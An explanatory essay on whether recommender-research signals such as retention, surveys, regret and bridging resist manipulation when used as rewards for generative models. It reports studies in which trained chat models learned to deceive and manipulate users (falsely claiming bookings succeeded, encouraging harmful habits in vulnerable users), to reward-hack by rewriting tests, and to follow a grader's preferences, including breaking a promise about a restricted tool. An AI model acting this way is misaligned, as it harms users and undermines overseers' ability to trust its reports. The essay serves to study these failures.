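# Retention, surveys, regret and bridging as rewards: do signals from recommender research resist manipulation when they train generative models?

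## How do recommenders and chat models learn from people, and where do people's biases enter?

A recommender system is software that selects a few posts, videos or articles from thousands or millions to show a particular person, and puts them in order. A generative language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, writes new text in response to a request. Companies tune both with records of how people react, such as what they click, how long they watch and which of two answers they prefer. They tune the system to increase a measured quantity called the reward signal. This signal is nearly always a proxy, which means it stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether the person was better off.

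People often react in ways they would not defend later. Recommender researchers have dealt with this problem for longer than chatbot developers have, and they have proposed several signals to replace clicks: whether people come back, what they say they want, what they later regret, and what people who normally disagree both approve of. Chatbot developers could use all four, but whether they should depends partly on how the two kinds of system learn, which differs more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

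### From clicks to a ranked feed

Early recommenders asked people to rate items. In the mid-1990s GroupLens, a system for the discussion network Usenet, invited readers to rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix later collected star ratings. Getting people to rate every post or film proved difficult, as Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts, so designers switched to recording actions people already took, such as clicks and purchases. The actions users take on an item, which also include likes, replies and watch time, are together called engagement. The surveys that platforms now add to their rankings are in part a return to asking users directly.

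A statistical model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the viewer is to like, reply to, share or otherwise engage with each candidate post. The ranking software multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds the products, and sorts the posts by the total. Twitter published its version of this formula in 2023, the first major platform to do so according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. The company, now called X, released its current weights and much more of its code in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

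JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through that code, counts about sixty predictions per post. A predicted like carries a weight of 0.5, a predicted reply 5, each predicted second of viewing 0.004, and a predicted report to the moderators minus 234. Take three posts, with made-up predictions for one viewer, and apply the weights for likes, replies and viewing time:

| Post | Chance of a like (× 0.5) | Chance of a reply (× 5) | Seconds of viewing (× 0.004) | Score |
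|---|---|---|---|---|
| A politician the viewer can't stand | 1% → 0.005 | 8% → 0.40 | 15 → 0.06 | 0.465 |
| A friend's holiday photo | 30% → 0.15 | 2% → 0.10 | 5 → 0.02 | 0.27 |
| A long explainer on a subject the viewer cares about | 10% → 0.05 | 1% → 0.05 | 40 → 0.16 | 0.26 |

The politician's post ranks first, almost entirely because the viewer is likely to argue. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the viewer will report the post would subtract 0.234 from its score and move it to the bottom. X also adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the author and viewer follow each other. If the friend's photo qualifies, its score rises to 0.57 and it ranks first. The weights apply to predictions about this one viewer, not to counts of what other people did, so the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) is wrong. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight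 to affect the ranking.

Real systems add many more terms to the sum. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, mentions hundreds. It also separates four levels at which a company can pursue a metric. The company can put the metric into the formula that ranks each post; use it to decide, after a test of a week or two, whether to launch a feature; compare its users with a holdout, a group that stays on an old version for months so that slow effects show up; or make the metric a goal for the whole company. "The platform maximises retention" may mean any of these, and they exert very different amounts of pressure. A term in the formula helps pick among thousands of posts every time someone opens the app, while a launch test picks between two versions of a feature.

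### From ratings to a chat model

After its first training, a language model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers change this by fine-tuning, which means training the existing model further. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it following the pattern of OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers until it responds to instructions. Next they collect comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts the reward signal, so that software can score any answer without asking a person. Finally, the chat model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure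 makes high-scoring text more likely. InstructGPT used about 33,000 requests for the comparisons and 31,000 for the last step.

A reward model boils an answer down to one number. In the common set-up, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, only differences between numbers matter. The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A lead of one point means 73 per cent, and a lead of three points means 95 per cent. Nothing in this arithmetic distinguishes a rater who prefers A because it is right from a rater who prefers A because it is charming.

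Without a brake, the last step would push the chat model towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to possible answers. The larger β is, the closer the chat model stays to its starting point and the less it can change to increase its reward. But the penalty depends only on the size of the change, so it is the same for a drift towards flattery as for an equally large drift towards accuracy.

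The standard set-up also ends after one reply. The model answers a request from a fixed list and receives a reward that does not depend on what the person would have written next. This kind of training gives a chat model no direct credit for bringing someone back the next day, so a developer who wants to reward return visits has to add that deliberately.

Developers can also use a reward model without training the chat model further. In best-of-N selection, the chat model writes N answers to the same request, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger N raises the expected top score. If the scores of random answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single answer averages 0.5, the best of four averages 0.8, and the best of sixteen averages about 0.94. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*,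 compare the result to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bid typically exceeds what the item is worth. With more answers to choose from, the winner is more likely to be one that the reward model scored too high. Best-of-N selection changes less than fine-tuning does, because it can only return answers that the chat model would sometimes have written anyway, but it often performs as well.

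### What people choose and what they value

Both procedures rely on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this assumption can fail, using the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or may hope the host will put the bowl out of reach. The host can't tell which from the empty bowl, and so doesn't know whether to refill it.

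Their model splits a user into an impulsive self that reaches for the next item and a reflective self that knows when it has had enough. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user continues without making a decision. If half of all items have that appeal, the user views an average of one extra item after the reflective self is done. If nine in ten have it, the average rises to nine. A platform that judges feeds by session length will wrongly conclude that the second feed is much better, even though the platform in this model aims only to improve the user's welfare.

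Kleinberg and his co-authors treat what people want on reflection as what they really want. That is debatable, because people also claim loftier tastes than they have. The gap between people's reflective wishes and their behavior is familiar, and four biases produce it in different ways.

Present bias is the tendency to give too much weight to immediate benefits. A viewer who meant to stop watching at 11:00 starts another episode at 10:55, and the platform logs an hour of watch time. A student with an essay due may rate a finished essay higher than an explanation that would have taught them to write one.

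Habit works more slowly. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) define habit formation as current use increasing future use, which can be harmless and may even reflect learning. It does damage when combined with self-control problems, where people plan to cut down and then don't. From a 2020 experiment with around 2,000 American adults, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31 per cent of the participants' social media use. The participants were not a representative sample, and people can overuse a product and still get a lot out of it. Even so, nearly a third is a large share of use for a ranking formula to count as preference.

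People's liking for flattery matters most for chat models, because a chat model can write flattery tailored to the user. Someone who submits a mediocre poem and receives two reviews may well prefer the kinder one, and the reward model will learn to score kinder reviews higher. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it was sycophantic.

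The politician reached the top of the example feed because people are drawn to outrage. They reply to posts that make them angry, and the formula counts a reply as interest. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users whose feeds amplified posts at odds with their declared values, and an earlier audit of Twitter's ranking pointed the same way. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, conceded that angry replies had been bringing people more of the same and said the extra weight for friends' posts was the remedy. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues found through simulations and experiments that people with more extreme views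 engage more actively, so a personalised ranking that rewards active engagement pulls everyone's news towards the extremes.

### Manipulation and other ways to raise a score

Reward hacking means raising the reward signal without providing the value it was meant to measure. It often doesn't involve influencing anyone. A coding model rewarded for passing tests may rewrite the tests. If a reward model has learned that raters liked longer answers on average, padding earns points even where every rater would find it tedious. Khalaf and colleagues define the term more narrowly and formally for methods such as best-of-N: past some threshold, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

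Manipulation means raising the signal by influencing or exploiting the person who supplies it, against that person's interests. Examples include flattering the poet for a better rating, showing an angry user more to be angry about, and cultivating a habit in someone who is trying to cut down. The definition does not require intent, so it applies to a ranking formula as well as a chatbot. It excludes influence that benefits the person, such as a chatbot persuading someone to see a doctor about a lump, even if that earns the chatbot a better rating.

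When people supply the ratings, a developer can tell the two problems apart by showing a suspicious answer to a rater. If the rater dislikes it, the reward model made a mistake, and more ratings will help to correct it. If the rater loves it but is worse off for it, the mistake is in the rating, and more ratings of the same sort will only make the reward model better at predicting that mistake. A developer could therefore improve a reward model by every ordinary measure of accuracy and end up with more manipulation.

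### The proposed replacements

Platforms looked for other signals even though engagement had not failed them commercially. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking by predicted engagement beats roughly chronological feeds on both time spent and return visits. But many participants at their workshop had seen engagement and quality move in opposite directions, and many thought that better posts would keep users for longer. Platforms also had to satisfy advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press. Legal pressure has since grown. In March 2026, Meta and Google were found liable in *K.G.M. v. Meta* for deliberately designing addictive platforms, as Allcott and his co-authors note.

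Retention is whether users come back to a service after a set time, such as a day or a month. Platforms use it in the hope that people eventually stop returning to things that waste their time, although habit also brings people back. Stated-preference surveys ask people what they want or value. The questions can be about one item ("Is this post worth your time?") or the whole experience. Few people answer them, so platforms train models to predict the answers and add the predictions to the ranking formula alongside likes and replies.

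Regret measures record whether people later wish they had not watched, used, bought or done something. They capture people's judgment on reflection rather than their first impulse, so they take longer to collect than clicks. Bridging-based ranking favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. A post that one side loves and the other hates ranks poorly, even if it gets many replies.

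## Why might a signal that is safe for ranking fail when it trains a generative model?

Platforms developed these signals to sort existing posts. A chatbot developer uses them to change what the model writes, so the model can raise the score in ways a ranking formula can't.

### Choosing a post and writing one

Suppose a video platform asks viewers "Was this worth your time?" and adds the predicted answer to its ranking formula. The ranking software can raise that score only by picking different videos. It can't show a video telling viewers that thoughtful people always answer yes unless one is already in the catalogue. A chat model rewarded using the same survey could write that line itself, along with many subtler ones that moderators wouldn't think to ban.

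A platform's stock of videos changes as creators notice which ones rank well and make more like them. But making videos takes time and money, and a moderator can take a bad one down. Nobody can go through a chat model's future answers and delete the bad ones. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) draws the same contrast, noting that a language model that recommends products has far fewer valid outputs than one that writes freely.

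A chat model can also tailor its answer more closely than a ranker, which matches each person to something made for many people. In a conversation, people volunteer their worries, their politics and often the answer they hope to hear. For example, someone who writes "I've basically decided to quit, I just need a push" has shown which reply will earn a thumbs-up.

A chat model can also influence ratings through the text it writes, because its answer is often the last thing a user reads before rating it. The answer may include an assurance that the figures are correct, omit a drawback or describe a success that never happened, and the user will rate it on that basis. People who post can ask for likes, but ranking software adds nothing to their posts.

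Finally, reward models do worst on text unlike their training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the harder developers optimise a chat model, the more often it produces such text. Accuracy on familiar text offers little reassurance, because reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar text, according to *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026). *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The chat model exploited this so persistently that training collapsed.

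The reward can also hide the damage by continuing to rise after the model's output has started to get worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks a model trained on medical questions. For the first 240 steps, both the training score and a separate score for true quality rose. The quality score then fell from a peak of 31.2 per cent, while the training score kept rising to 72 per cent.

Better reward models would reduce failures like the apologies but would do little about tailored answers and misleading reports, where the human rating itself is wrong.

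### A worked example

Suppose the scores of a chat model's ordinary answers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One answer in a hundred is manipulative. It harms the person who rates it but wins them over, so it always scores 4. The software draws N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

The chance that all N answers are ordinary is 0.99^N, so the chance that at least one is manipulative is 1 − 0.99^N.

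| Answers drawn | At least one is manipulative | Average score of the best ordinary answer | A manipulative answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.5 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 2.5 | 63.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 3.2 | 96.9% |

An ordinary answer scores above 4 only about once in 32,000 tries, so a manipulative answer nearly always has the highest score when one is drawn. If 1 per cent of the answers a model writes are manipulative, and users see only the highest-scoring of every 1,000 draws, then 97 per cent of the answers they see are manipulative.

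The same arithmetic applies to a ranker with ten manipulative posts in a stock of 1,000, but a moderator can remove those posts, and ranking can't bring them back. In a chat model, the 1 per cent is a tendency, and training strengthens it. Suppose the developer keeps the best of ten answers to each request and trains the model to write like the winners. If a manipulative answer won whenever there was one among the ten, and the model copied the winners perfectly, manipulative answers would make up 9.6 per cent of its output after one round, 63 per cent after two and more than 99.9 per cent after three, because three rounds of choosing from ten amount to one choice from a thousand.

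The penalty for straying from the starting model slows this down. The ideal solution to the formula with β multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. The manipulative share rises from 1 per cent to 25 per cent when β is 1, and to 80 per cent when β is 0.5.

The result in this example depends heavily on manipulative answers scoring 4. If they scored 2, they would win 7.8 per cent of the time with ten draws, 6.6 per cent with a hundred and almost never with a thousand, because the best ordinary answers would beat them. Drawing more answers would then make the model safer. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) develops this idea for problems with checkable answers, treating selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. *Whether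 or Where?* (2026) adds that where the scoring errors fall among the top scores determines how many draws it takes before selection can backfire.

So for training to favour manipulation, manipulation has to score higher than the best honest answer. A correct solution to a maths problem can get full marks, but even the best honest review of a mediocre poem may score much lower, at least when the poet is the judge. Reward models make large mistakes even in maths. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows a long, methodical-looking wrong answer that scored at the 99.8th percentile, or about 2.9 on the scale of the example.

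### Simulated users with something to exploit

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that resembles the worked example. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained Meta model, and trained it on simulated user feedback. A second language model played the user and rated replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers sampled 160 conversations per environment. They treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and trained the model towards them, and treated the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down and trained the model away from them. They then repeated the process with the updated model.

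They built four settings:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Has a harmful habit and wants encouragement | Encourage it, including drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, stall or talk the user out of the trip |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
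| Political questions | Asks about a contested subject | Agree with the user's politics, however extreme |

In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model described this as a temporary loan and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. Before training, the model had almost always behaved properly in most settings, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed harmful behaviour.

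At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers added users who preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their habits, while treating everyone else properly. In a set of 160 conversations, about three would involve exploitable users, and these could all fit in the top sixteenth, which holds ten.

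The initial profiles described exploitable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, so the researchers tried less obvious clues, this time with half of the users exploitable. In one version, the groups differed only in favourite colour, and the model learned to exploit people who liked red. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, and the model had to infer each user's group from later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 per cent of those with other users.

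Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data improved the model's results on safety tests but did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped more. In booking assistance, though, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings but taught it to discourage people from booking at all, which is harder to spot. General tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training on user feedback. When 2 per cent of the therapy users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same on those tests as the starting model.

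Most of the training covered just one or two exchanges. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and did not significantly increase harm compared with the short version. They expect better methods to make manipulation over long conversations more effective. That worry is reasonable, but they did not demonstrate it, so the experiment offers little direct evidence about slow signals such as retention.

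The simulated users are the bigger limitation. The researchers' prompts determined what each kind of user rewarded, the booking tool always failed, and users who followed the risky advice always had a good time. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that targeting can emerge even if only a small minority of users is exploitable. That answers the objection that most people are more sensible than the simulated users, but it leaves open how often real users reward harmful advice and whether they reveal their susceptibility as readily. Training on real people's reactions, as Meta has done with heart reactions, gives more direct evidence on these questions.

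Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) later varied the set-up in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 models in three of the four settings, leaving out bookings, and made half of the users exploitable. They point out that picking the extremes from 160 conversations lets even a rare harmful reply into training if it scores well. Their method compared only five answers to the same message, which makes behaviour the model seldom shows less likely to appear.

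Under this gentler pressure, larger models exploited people less in therapy talk, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In action advice and political questions, larger models exploited people more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. The larger models seemed to respond well to explicit warnings, such as a therapist's role or a description of the user as vulnerable, but they were also better at picking up hints in how people wrote. In therapy talk, two models without safety training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models. Models could also earn high rewards harmlessly, for instance by asking the user questions. A flawed signal can therefore still reward good behaviour, and whether a model learns that behaviour depends partly on what the model was like before this training.

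A model trained to please a simulated audience can also appeal to real people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, using the versions that a simulated audience preferred. In the one check with human participants, people chose a trained model's product descriptions over the original model's 56.2 per cent of the time. A separate judge model found that misrepresentation in that model's pitches rose only from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, so deception can't explain much of its appeal. Most of the harms that El and Zou measured increased, but disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent for one model and fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent for the other.

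### The same scores, used for ranking and for training

*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, using a single set of scores first to rank and then to train a language model. The scores come from collaborative filtering, a standard recommender technique that predicts what a person will want from patterns in many people's histories.

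In one study, researchers first taught a small language model to name the next product in a person's Amazon history. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, using a fixed collaborative-filtering model's score for each suggestion as the reward. The language model could name only products in the catalogue, so it could not write persuasive text.

The language model still learned a shortcut, which was to put a narrower range of products first. In the main test, on beauty products, it put 1,317 different products first across 15,750 test users before training on the scores, and 837 afterwards. The collaborative-filtering model put 3,407 different products first when it ranked the catalogue directly. On sports products, training cut the language model's number from 840 to 169.

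For beauty products, the overall share of people whose actual next product appeared in the top ten fell only slightly, from 8.51 to 8.43 per cent. But among people whose next product was moderately popular, that share fell by 9 to 56 per cent across the four combinations of product category and coding scheme. A developer watching only the overall figure could have missed this drop.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues split each score in two:

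score for this person and product = the product's average score across people + this person's difference from that average.

Training on the average alone left only 32 different beauty products in first place, compared with 1,830 when training used the personal difference alone. The average, which ignores the user, therefore contributed to the collapse, probably because learning to suggest the same product to everyone is easier than learning to use each person's history.

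Subtracting each product's average from the reward largely reversed the narrowing. Also putting the personal differences for every product on a similar scale usually worked even better. For sports, the number of different products ranked first rose from 169 to 699 with the first correction and to 1,652 with both. Accuracy improved on sports products and fell slightly on beauty products. Making the general-purpose penalty for straying ten times larger did little about the narrowing, changing the number of products ranked first by at most about 23.

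This study used past purchasing data and measured variety and accuracy, so it doesn't show manipulation. But it does show that a scorer can rank well and still make a poor reward, even with a fixed stock of products. For chat models, praise might be the nearest equivalent of a product that scores well with everyone. A developer could try subtracting the average reward for praise, as Li and colleagues subtracted the average for each product. But this would not remove flattery tailored to one person, because the correction keeps the personalised part of the score, and the models that Williams and colleagues trained did their damage through personalisation.

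### Models that learn to side with the grader

A model could have learned each bad habit described so far without inferring that it was being graded. It might have learned to agree because agreement tends to increase its reward. A model that infers what its grader rewards and acts on that would be harder to correct, because it could adjust as soon as it learned about a new signal.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and left out safety training. They wrote thousands of fictional memos, articles and other documents, and fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of them. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Any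 difference in behaviour between the copies should then show whose preference the model follows.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted editing tool that it needed to finish the job. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version already broke its promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so the larger change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty, which made it much more honest.

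The same trend appeared even in trivial choices, such as between single and double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership grew during training, while its choices between other authorities changed much less. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

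The evidence for a rise during ordinary training comes from one run, mostly on short programming tasks, where the grader was software that scores code. It is unknown whether a chatbot trained on surveys or return visits would come to track those signals in the same way. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model may be most aware of what earns reward in conversations, since that is where it was trained. If so, replacing thumbs-up with a better survey might teach the model a new fact about its grader without changing its underlying aim.

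### Four tests for a signal

These experiments suggest four questions to ask of any signal before using it as a reward.

1. Can the signal rise without the value rising? Almost any proxy can, so the useful comparison is between the best score that manipulation can earn and the best that honest work can earn. If honest answers reach the top, stronger selection may help. If they don't, it will favour manipulation.

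2. Can the model infer who is rating? A model that can tell exploitable users from others can treat each group differently and still look good on average. Paid annotators are harder to target individually, because the model usually knows nothing about them, although it can still learn tricks that work on most people.

3. Can the model's output change the rater's judgement before the developer records the signal? The simulated customers gave good ratings to bookings that didn't exist. Waiting until they reached the airport would have exposed the lie, which is the idea behind hindsight training. Waiting doesn't help if the consequences stay hidden, and it can give a model more time to influence the person.

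4. Has anyone trained a generative model on the signal and measured an independent outcome? The outcome has to come from something other than the reward, such as whether the booking exists or whether a person's health improved. A successful ranking experiment doesn't count, and neither does a reward that went up during training. Simulated thumbs-up pass only in part: Williams and colleagues trained on them and measured harm separately, but with no real users.

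## Do return visits show that a recommender serves its users?

Flattery can get a thumbs-up within seconds, but it is harder to get a return visit that way. A week later, a user whose poem was flattered may have shown it to someone else, and a viewer will have had time to notice that an app takes up their evenings. If they come back anyway, they may well be benefiting from it.

### Counting who comes back

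Companies measure retention in several ways. If 1,000 people open an app on Monday and 600 of them open it again on Tuesday, next-day retention is 60 per cent. If 450 of the original 1,000 open it 30 days later, 30-day retention is 45 per cent. The number of daily active users is a cruder measure, because an advertising campaign can raise it while existing users are leaving.

All of these are awkward to use as rewards, partly because people's visiting habits change slowly and rarely. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) looked at 2 million people who seldom visited a platform with billions of users. Five months later, only 2.3 per cent of them had become frequent visitors. In a longer, ten-month record, the people who made that change took a median of 14 weeks, and some of them had periods of visiting more and less often along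 the way.

It is also hard to tell which recommendations led to a return visit. If someone watches 80 videos on Monday and comes back on Tuesday, the return is a single signal for all 80. Most of the videos probably made no difference, and the person may have come back only because a friend sent a link.

Even testing a single change to the ranking takes a huge number of people. Suppose 30-day retention is 80 per cent and a better formula would raise it to 80.1 per cent. For a four-in-five chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a company needs about

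2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 2.5 million people

in each of two groups, and then it has to wait a month. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Your Next Experiment by Learning Better Proxy Metrics From Past Experiments*, describe the usual predicament at Netflix: a test shows that clicks went up, but it can't show what happened to long-term retention. Companies can afford to test only a few combinations of ranking weights this way. Records of ordinary use are cheaper, but they mislead. People who write long comments may come back more often because they are keen, whatever the ranking does. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms have not agreed on a best method.

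### Predicting a return instead of waiting for one

Platforms usually get around this by using a surrogate, an early signal that predicts the later outcome. The idea comes from medicine, where a trial might measure blood pressure instead of waiting years to count strokes. They search their records for behaviour that tends to come before more frequent visits, then reward the recommender for producing that behaviour.

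Wang and colleagues, who worked at Google, divided 20 weeks of records into fortnights. For each person, they measured things such as the range of topics, the share of items finished or nearly finished, and the time between visits to the home page in each fortnight. They then used a statistical model to predict from the first two fortnights who would end up visiting often. Given one person who became a frequent visitor and one who didn't, the model scored the frequent visitor higher 69 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.69), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Among people who had started out equally active, the figure was 57 to 63 per cent.

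A wide range of topics and short gaps between home page visits were among the most consistent predictors, so the researchers built each into the reward of a working recommender. For topics, they used

new reward = old reward × e^(5 × change in diversity),

where diversity is the entropy of the person's recent viewing, −Σ p ln p, and p is each topic's share. Take someone whose last ten videos were five on cooking and five on football. If the recommender gets them to watch a gardening video, diversity rises from 0.69 to 0.93 and the reward more than triples. A sixth cooking video earns 2 per cent less than it did before. For the home page, the best version multiplied the reward by 11 whenever the person came back within a set time and watched something properly.

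Both changes made people visit more often in live experiments. The topic reward also raised a measure of overall enjoyment, and its effects grew as the experiment went on. These results are a real success for the method, since behaviour that predicts frequent visits doesn't necessarily cause them. But Wang and colleagues treated more frequent visits as a sign of a better experience, and a recommender that got people into the habit of checking the home page every hour would also earn the elevenfold reward. Their experiments therefore can't settle whether the extra visits did people any good.

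Netflix has a clearer interest in retention because its members pay by the month. Even so, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, call it impractical to optimise for retention alone. They score each recommendation by what the member does with it, such as playing a series, finishing it and giving it a thumbs-up. A member may take weeks to finish a series, so another model predicts the actions that haven't happened yet, and the recommender trains on both observed and predicted actions. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2026) note in *Impatient Bandits* that waiting for the full reward slows learning, while short-term proxies reflect the long-term goal imperfectly.

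Netflix has run into that imperfection often. Its engineers improve a model's score on past data, but live tests then show no gain in long-term satisfaction, or a loss. Pan and colleagues then revise the proxy and test again. Netflix notices the problem because it keeps a slower measure outside the reward and checks it before launching anything.

### Asking people whether they'll be back

Researchers at Meta tried a more direct surrogate in *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Straight after a video, they asked people how likely they were "to return to [platform] to view more posts like this", with five answers from very unlikely to very likely. They collected 63,708 responses in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025, using randomly chosen videos that included ones people had skipped. In separate surveys, they asked whether a video was worth the viewer's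 time or matched the viewer's interests.

They then tested whether an answer helped predict if the person would come back the next day and watch more than a trivial number of videos. This was a demanding test because the baseline model already had four weeks of the person's behaviour, that day's activity, the video's topic and the person's reaction to the video.

| What the model knew | Correct, all users | AUC, all users | Correct, users with little history | AUC, users with little history |
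|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Also "likely to return" | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Also "worth your time" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Also "matches your interests" | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

The return question clearly helped predict return visits. Among users with little history, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of a return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment.

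Answers to the "worth your time" question didn't improve the prediction of return visits at all. If people come back because the videos serve them, someone who has just found a video worthwhile should be slightly more likely to return. One video in a day's viewing may be too little to go on, but the return question also concerned one video. The "worth your time" question may instead be too easy to say yes to, since participants in the Cunningham workshop complained that people rarely give anything below a four out of five.

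Alternatively, answers to the return question may give the model more information about the person than about the video. Someone who opens the app every night can truthfully answer "very likely" about a video they didn't care about. The four weeks of past behaviour should account for most of a nightly habit, but not for a plan to delete the app tomorrow. If the question picks up such plans, it could predict returns very well and still be a poor guide to which videos should rank higher.

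The ranking experiment matters more than the prediction. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to estimate the chance that a given viewer would answer positively about a given video. The ranking software added a fixed bonus to the video's score if the estimate was above 0.76 and subtracted a penalty if it was below 0.38, with larger penalties for lower estimates. It left the score alone in between. They set the thresholds so that 80% of bonuses would go to videos with a positive answer and 60% of penalties to videos with a negative one.

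Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.004 to 0.056), or about one extra session for every 3,300. (Bakhshi and colleagues write "percentage points", which makes little sense for a count of sessions.) Likes rose more, by 0.17 per cent, while reported content fell by 1.36 per cent and "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6 per cent.

The signal was designed to bring people back, but it therefore had very little effect on return visits and did noticeably more to reduce how often people saw videos they disliked. That is encouraging, although the fall in complaints was partly built in, because the model that estimated the answers included signs of negative feedback among its inputs. In a 2025 preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues described the question as capturing longer-term intentions. The published version limits the claim to returns over a short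 period and states that the results don't by themselves establish longer-run value for users.

### A month and two years at Facebook

The best public examples of how much can change after the first two weeks come from the Cunningham workshop. Its organisers drafted 20 propositions about ranking, and 18 participants from seven platforms, three universities and an institute debated them for eight hours. Much of what they agreed on rests on company experiments that outsiders can't inspect, so the published cases matter more.

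In long-running experiments on several platforms, engagement ranking continued to outperform roughly chronological feeds for months or years. The publicly available figures mostly measure viewing rather than return visits. In 2020, chronological feeds cut time spent by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months, and Twitter's chronological group saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day. The platforms' normal rankings contained many terms besides engagement, including measures of quality, so the whole difference can't be attributed to engagement.

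Published cases from Facebook and YouTube support the participants' view that better posts keep users for longer. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality signals, which are scores that don't depend on who sees the post, such as a prediction that it is clickbait or spam. After one month, those users were more active by most measures and saw around 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted trashy and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and grown.

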